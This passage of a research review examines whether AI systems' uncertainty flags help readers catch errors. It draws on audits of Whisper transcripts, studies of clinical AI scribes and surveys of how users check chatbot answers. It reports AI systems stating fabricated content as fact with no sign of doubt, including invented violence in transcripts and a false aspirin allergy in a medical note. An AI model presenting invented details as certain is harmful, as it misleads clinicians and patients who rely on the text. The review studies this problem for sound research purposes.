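In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested highlights meant to reassure readers. Their method makes a language model tag the facts in its answer that come from the question, so that readers can match them to the question. Under time pressure, the highlights helped people recognise right answers more quickly and accurately. When the answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make people believe it was right. An answer can use every fact in the question correctly and still contain faulty reasoning.

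Other results give little sign that marking some answers falsely reassures people about the rest. In the 2024 hedging experiment, both hedging groups also saw some answers without a hedge. People agreed with 80% of these in the first-person group and 85% in the impersonal group, close to the 81% among people who never saw a hedge. If the hedges had made the unhedged answers seem verified, both figures should have been clearly higher than 81%.

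A similar rough check of the programming experiment, based on its published averages, implies that the edit marks covered about 23% of the tokens and that programmers changed about 13% of the remaining tokens whether or not the marks were visible. However, people who relied on the marks may have stopped too early. In the base 7 task, deleting the marked "0" made the code pass every test but left a bug in a rare case. Three of the nine programmers with edit marks submitted that version, about the same proportion as in the other groups. They took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for those without marks and 9.1 for those with probability marks.

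## Audits, surveys and records of real use

Experimenters choose how many errors their participants see, and often make half the answers wrong. Audits can measure how often systems fabricate text without planted errors, and records of edits and conversations can show whether people check the text without being asked. But few of these studies record whether the system had marked any text as doubtful, so they provide more evidence about the need for flags than about their effect.

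### The Whisper audit of 2023

Koenecke and colleagues audited Whisper in 2023, so their figures come from a system that OpenAI has since changed. They used interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut nearly 40 hours of recordings from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each. They ran the segments through OpenAI's online service once in April and once in May.

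To find fabrications, the researchers looked for segments in which the two transcripts differed by several tokens and were longer than the correct text. Invented text usually changed from run to run, even at the default temperature of 0, while correctly transcribed words stayed the same. Manual review confirmed fabrications in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Those segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, so 125 segments had fabrications in both runs and 62 in only one.

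A system could also flag its own fabrications by comparing two runs, since the comparison needs no correct transcript. The audit can't be used to judge how well this would work, because its count left out any fabrication that was the same in both runs. Barański and colleagues later found that Whisper often repeats stock phrases such as "thank you", so the true rate of fabrication was probably above 1.4%.

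Of the 312 transcripts, 38% contained something harmful. Invented violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19%; false names, relationships or illnesses in 13%; and false signs of authority, such as website links, in 8%. In one recording, a speaker described a boy who was about to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that the boy had killed a number of people.

Fabrications appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses contributed to the difference, since they made up 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia and 15% of the rest. In a regression that also controlled for age, education and other factors, fabrications increased with both the share of silence and the number of words.

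Pauses alone do not seem to explain the gap between the groups. The published coefficients imply that the longer pauses of speakers with aphasia raised the odds of a fabrication by about 28%, but that their fewer words per segment lowered the odds by about 20%, so the two effects nearly cancel. Barański and colleagues later found stronger evidence that stretches without speech cause fabrications when they added such stretches to recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly.

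In December 2023, the researchers reran the 187 segments, and only 12 still produced fabrications. They attribute the improvement to updates OpenAI made in late November. It is less clear how far the overall rate fell. Of 250 randomly sampled segments, mostly from speakers with aphasia, one had a new fabrication, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from almost zero to about 2%.

### Fabrication beyond Whisper

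Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. They found no comparable fabrications and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison favoured the other services because the researchers had selected the segments for Whisper's failures, so a service that invented text only on other recordings would still have scored zero.

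Later tests have found fabrications in recognisers from several other developers. In *HALAS*, Barański and colleagues found them in all seven systems they tested, including three from NVIDIA. Waldendorf and colleagues found them in up to 20% of the transcripts that Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B produced from noisy telephone calls. These recordings were much harder to transcribe than the AphasiaBank interviews, so the rates do not show that newer systems are worse than Whisper was in 2023.

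Whisper's settings also affect how much it fabricates. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) describes a test on recordings from a poetry archive in which some runs of Whisper added text after the audio had ended. The main trial used options that OpenAI had added to reduce fabrication. In that trial, Whisper added no text after the end, and its rate of inserted words equalled the average for all the systems. One of these options skips long silences, but users have to switch it on, and Koenecke and colleagues had not used it.

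### Three clinical scribes

A clinical scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, which a clinician then checks and signs. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. The consultations were simulated: 57 were between UK clinicians and actors, 45 came from a US research collection, and 40 were written by the team. The scribes produced 565 notes.

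Claude Opus 5 searched every note in twelve passes, flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute each of the 5,898, and GPT-5.4 settled any disagreement. The 618 findings that survived came from 177 notes, 31.3% of the total. Different passes often found the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate the findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

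The largest group, with 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. In one note, the prescribed dose of paracetamol was half what the clinician had said. Another 93 concerned invented names or sexes, and 42 concerned physical examinations that could not have happened because the consultation was by telephone.

Several of these errors began with inaudible speech. When one patient's name was inaudible, the scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could have led a doctor to withhold a standard treatment for a heart attack. A recogniser may well have been uncertain at these points, but the notes stated the invented details as fact and gave clinicians no sign of any uncertainty. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the scribes left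 a gap or marked something as unknown.

The scribes had no patient records, which in many clinics would supply the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The study did not compare the scribes' notes with notes written by clinicians, so it cannot show whether scribes make more errors than clinicians do.

### How the reviewer's instruction changes the error rate

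Fox and colleagues then tested how much their results depended on the strictness of the review. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and had the same model, Claude Opus 5, review them again using the same evidence but a more lenient instruction. The original instruction was to reject a finding if there was any defensible reason to do so. The new one was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even for something minor.

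| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The figures of 9.3% and 79.0% are shares of the possible errors, not of the scribes' statements. The last column is closer to what a hospital would call an error rate, and that rate more than tripled even though the notes were unchanged. Anyone who quotes an error rate for a scribe should therefore say how the reviewers decided what counted as an error.

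The same problem affects any measurement of flags. If a scribe had marked exactly these 1,295 passages as doubtful, its flags would have had a precision of 9.3% by the strict standard and 79.0% by the lenient one. The choice of standard can also change comparisons between products. The share of possible errors upheld differed 4.5-fold between the scribes under the strict review and 1.2-fold under the lenient one, and two of the scribes swapped ranks.

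Checks by clinicians did not settle which standard was better. Fox, a physician, upheld 20 of 21 findings from the strict review without knowing which items had passed it, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also accepted all 13 of the findings they saw that the strict review had rejected. Either the strict review had rejected real errors, or the clinicians tended to agree with any reported error.

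The authors have a commercial interest in the subject, because they build tools for evaluating AI systems and the paper advises buyers to ask for better evaluation. They did the work at Composo, received no outside funding and used none of their commercial products to measure the errors. They have published their prompts and findings but withhold the notes and the names of the scribes, so outsiders cannot reproduce the figures for each product.

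Regulators rely on the clinician's review without knowing how many errors it catches. According to Fox and colleagues, a scribe that summarises consultations is not a medical device in Great Britain as long as a clinician checks the summaries. NHS England tells organisations to obtain a supplier's error rate before adopting a scribe, but sets no standard for measuring it.

### Missing information

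Omissions are hard to flag because there is no text to mark, just as a speech recogniser has no score for a word it leaves out. Fox and colleagues cite three earlier audits in which people looked for the errors, and omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. In the strict review the share was 23%, partly because the reviewing models confirmed suspected omissions a quarter as often as suspected fabrications.

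*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by the same four authors, examines this weakness using the planted errors described earlier. Across eight ways of prompting a model to review notes, the model gave the faulty version the worse score in 79% to 94% of pairs when content had been added or altered. When content was missing, it did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, little better than guessing.

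One paper argues that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to check. Two methods that first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did better. One caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. The other caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both failed when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another part.

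These methods are outside checks because they compare the note with the transcript, but they assume that the transcript is right. If the recogniser dropped a sentence about an allergy, the allergy would be missing from both texts, and the comparison would not reveal the error.

### Confidence scores in current products

Developers can still get confidence scores from several transcription services, but not from every new model. OpenAI's 2026 reference page *Transcriptions* lists the log-probability of each token as an output for two models, gpt-4o-transcribe and gpt-4o-mini-transcribe. OpenAI describes these values as a way to understand the model's confidence in the transcript. The page doesn't list this output for the newer gpt-transcribe.

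A more detailed format gives each segment's average log-probability, compression ratio and no-speech probability, the three numbers that Whisper's built-in checks use, but no scores for individual words. The accompanying advice is to treat a segment as silent if its no-speech probability is above 1.0 and its average log-probability is below −1. This appears to be a mistake, because no probability can exceed 1, so a developer who followed the rule would never discard a segment.

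An older version of Google's transcription service can give each word a confidence score, according to Google Cloud's *Enable word-level confidence*. The more recent model, Chirp 3, also returns a number for each word, but Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription* warns that "it isn't truly a confidence score". An application that used this number to underline words would appear to flag doubtful text, but Google gives no assurance that it would be doing so.

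According to AssemblyAI's *How are word/transcript level confidence scores calculated?*, each word's score comes from the model's own probabilities, and the transcript's score is the average of its word scores.

| Service or model | What developers receive |
|---|---|
| gpt-4o-transcribe, gpt-4o-mini-transcribe | Log-probability of each token, on request |
| gpt-transcribe | No confidence output listed |
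| OpenAI's detailed format | Three numbers per segment, none per word |
| Google's older service | Word scores, if switched on |
| Google's Chirp 3 | A number per word that is not a true confidence score |
| AssemblyAI | Word scores and their average |

An average score can easily hide a fabrication. If a transcript has 490 words that each score 0.95 and an invented sentence of ten words that each score 0.20, the average is still 0.935. In practice, the invented words might well score high too.

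These outputs go to developers, who decide whether readers see them. Some services also return each word's start and end times, so an application can let readers click a word to hear that part of the recording. If a sentence was invented, they would hear silence or different words, even if the recogniser had assigned it high confidence. Google warns that switching on word times in Chirp 3 can make the transcript somewhat worse. To allow the same check, a scribe would also need to link each statement in the note to the transcript passage that supports it. Fox and colleagues judged only the text of the notes, so their results do not show whether any of the three scribes offered such links or displayed confidence levels.

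Links to sources are more common in chat products. Warren and colleagues describe them as a usual feature of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but note that the links can misrepresent a source or lead to one that does not exist. A link lets the reader check a statement but, unlike a flag, doesn't suggest which statements most need checking.

### How often people say they check

In May 2025, before their experiment with chatbot screenshots, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified a chatbot's answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did.

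The most common checks were searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and looking at what other people had said. The least common were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about a health question. Asking for a rating takes an extra step, so people who don't ask might still pay attention to a flag that appeared automatically. Asking may also be of little help, since several recent models give almost the same confidence ratings to their right and wrong answers.

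The figure of 94.7% could include people who check only one answer in fifty, since they also verify "some of the time". People may also overstate how often they check. In the search chatbot experiment described earlier, participants said they had used the linked sources about twice as often as the logs recorded a click. Four of the six authors worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot, while they did the research.

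Other surveys are less encouraging. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites one in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying it, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked it. These results need not conflict with the American survey, since a person can check some answers and rely on others unchecked.

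Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about how users recognise fabrications. About two thirds of those who used language models had noticed at least one. Of these, 58% said they had recognised it by poor content, such as an answer that contradicted itself. This is consistent with people mainly noticing clumsy fabrications. The survey misses those that read well, because people who believed them cannot report them. One participant had not noticed any but couldn't rule out having been affected.

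When asked how fabrications had affected their trust, 49% of users said it had not changed, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some of the last group lost trust only when the survey showed them an example.

### What clinicians change in draft notes

Edits are better evidence of behaviour than survey answers. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts by two commercial AI scribes with the notes that clinicians at University of California Health signed. It covered 62,811 note sections and counted hedges, words such as "likely" or "may" that express doubt.

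When clinicians replaced part of a sentence, the text they removed contained 6,990 hedges and the replacement text contained 10,381. They added hedges to 4,803 sections that had none in the replaced text and removed all hedges from 3,135. Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tended to make the drafts less certain. This would suggest that scribes write with too much confidence.

Most of the increase, however, seems to come from longer text. The replaced passages averaged 3.8 words per section before editing and 5.45 afterwards. That works out to about 2.9 hedges per 100 words for the scribes and 3.0 for the clinicians. The list of hedges also included common words such as "or" and "if", which appear more times in any longer text.

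Direct substitutions are better evidence of a shift towards doubt. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times, the most common substitution, and to "possible" another 20 times. The reverse changes are not among the ten most frequent. But these numbers are small for a collection of this size, and almost 90% of sections had no edit that affected hedging.

The comparison also doesn't include the recordings. A clinician who changes "likely" to "possibly" may be correcting the scribe or may have had second thoughts after the consultation. When a clinician leaves a statement alone, the records don't show whether it was right or the clinician missed an error.

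### Checking in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how users reply to chatbot answers. They used 489,283 answers and replies from two collections of real conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one they had agreed to contribute to research. A language model classified each reply. Replies that asked for evidence or confirmation counted as checking, and replies that disputed the answer or offered a correction counted as challenging.

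Users replied to 368,644 answers that contained something checkable, and they checked or challenged 28.7% of them. The rate varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five such replies, it was about 71% or higher in the top tenth.

Some answers expressed uncertainty, which is the closest thing to self-flagging in these records. After adjusting for topic, model and answer length, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after these answers than after others, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In requests for technical help, uncertainty went with slightly more checking and less challenging.

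These associations are small, and the wording may not cause them. A difficult question could make a chatbot hedge and also make the user more likely to check. Overall, the features of an answer predicted the user's next move poorly, with an AUC of 0.55. The topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation predicted it slightly better, with an AUC of 0.59.

Answers often referred to outside authority without offering a way to check it. Biswas and Lin detected references to authorities such as research or experts in 31.9% of answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. Users may have seen more links than the records contain. In data from the search chatbot Perplexity, about 40% of answers that seemed to cite a source had no link or source saved with them.

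The records also omit any checking outside the conversation. Someone who searched the web, found that the answer was right and moved on would count as accepting it, while someone who asked "are you sure?" would count as checking, even though their only evidence came from the same chatbot. Biswas and Lin did not judge whether the answers were true, so the data cannot show whether users questioned the false ones.

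### Records that would test flags

Fox and colleagues propose a study of which errors clinicians catch before they sign a note. To test self-flagging, the study would also need to save each passage's confidence score, whether the screen showed a mark on it, and what the clinician changed. It would need the recording too, so that auditors could check for fabrications in passages nobody edited.

Even a complete record of edits could be misleading, because flagged passages contain more errors if the flags work at all, and clinicians would edit them more often even if they couldn't see the flags. A hospital could measure the effect of showing the flags by hiding them in a random share of notes and comparing how many errors remained after signing. If one passage in a hundred were fabricated, auditors would have to check about 20,000 passages to find 200 fabrications, and many more to learn how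 people treat the few that the system wrote with high confidence.
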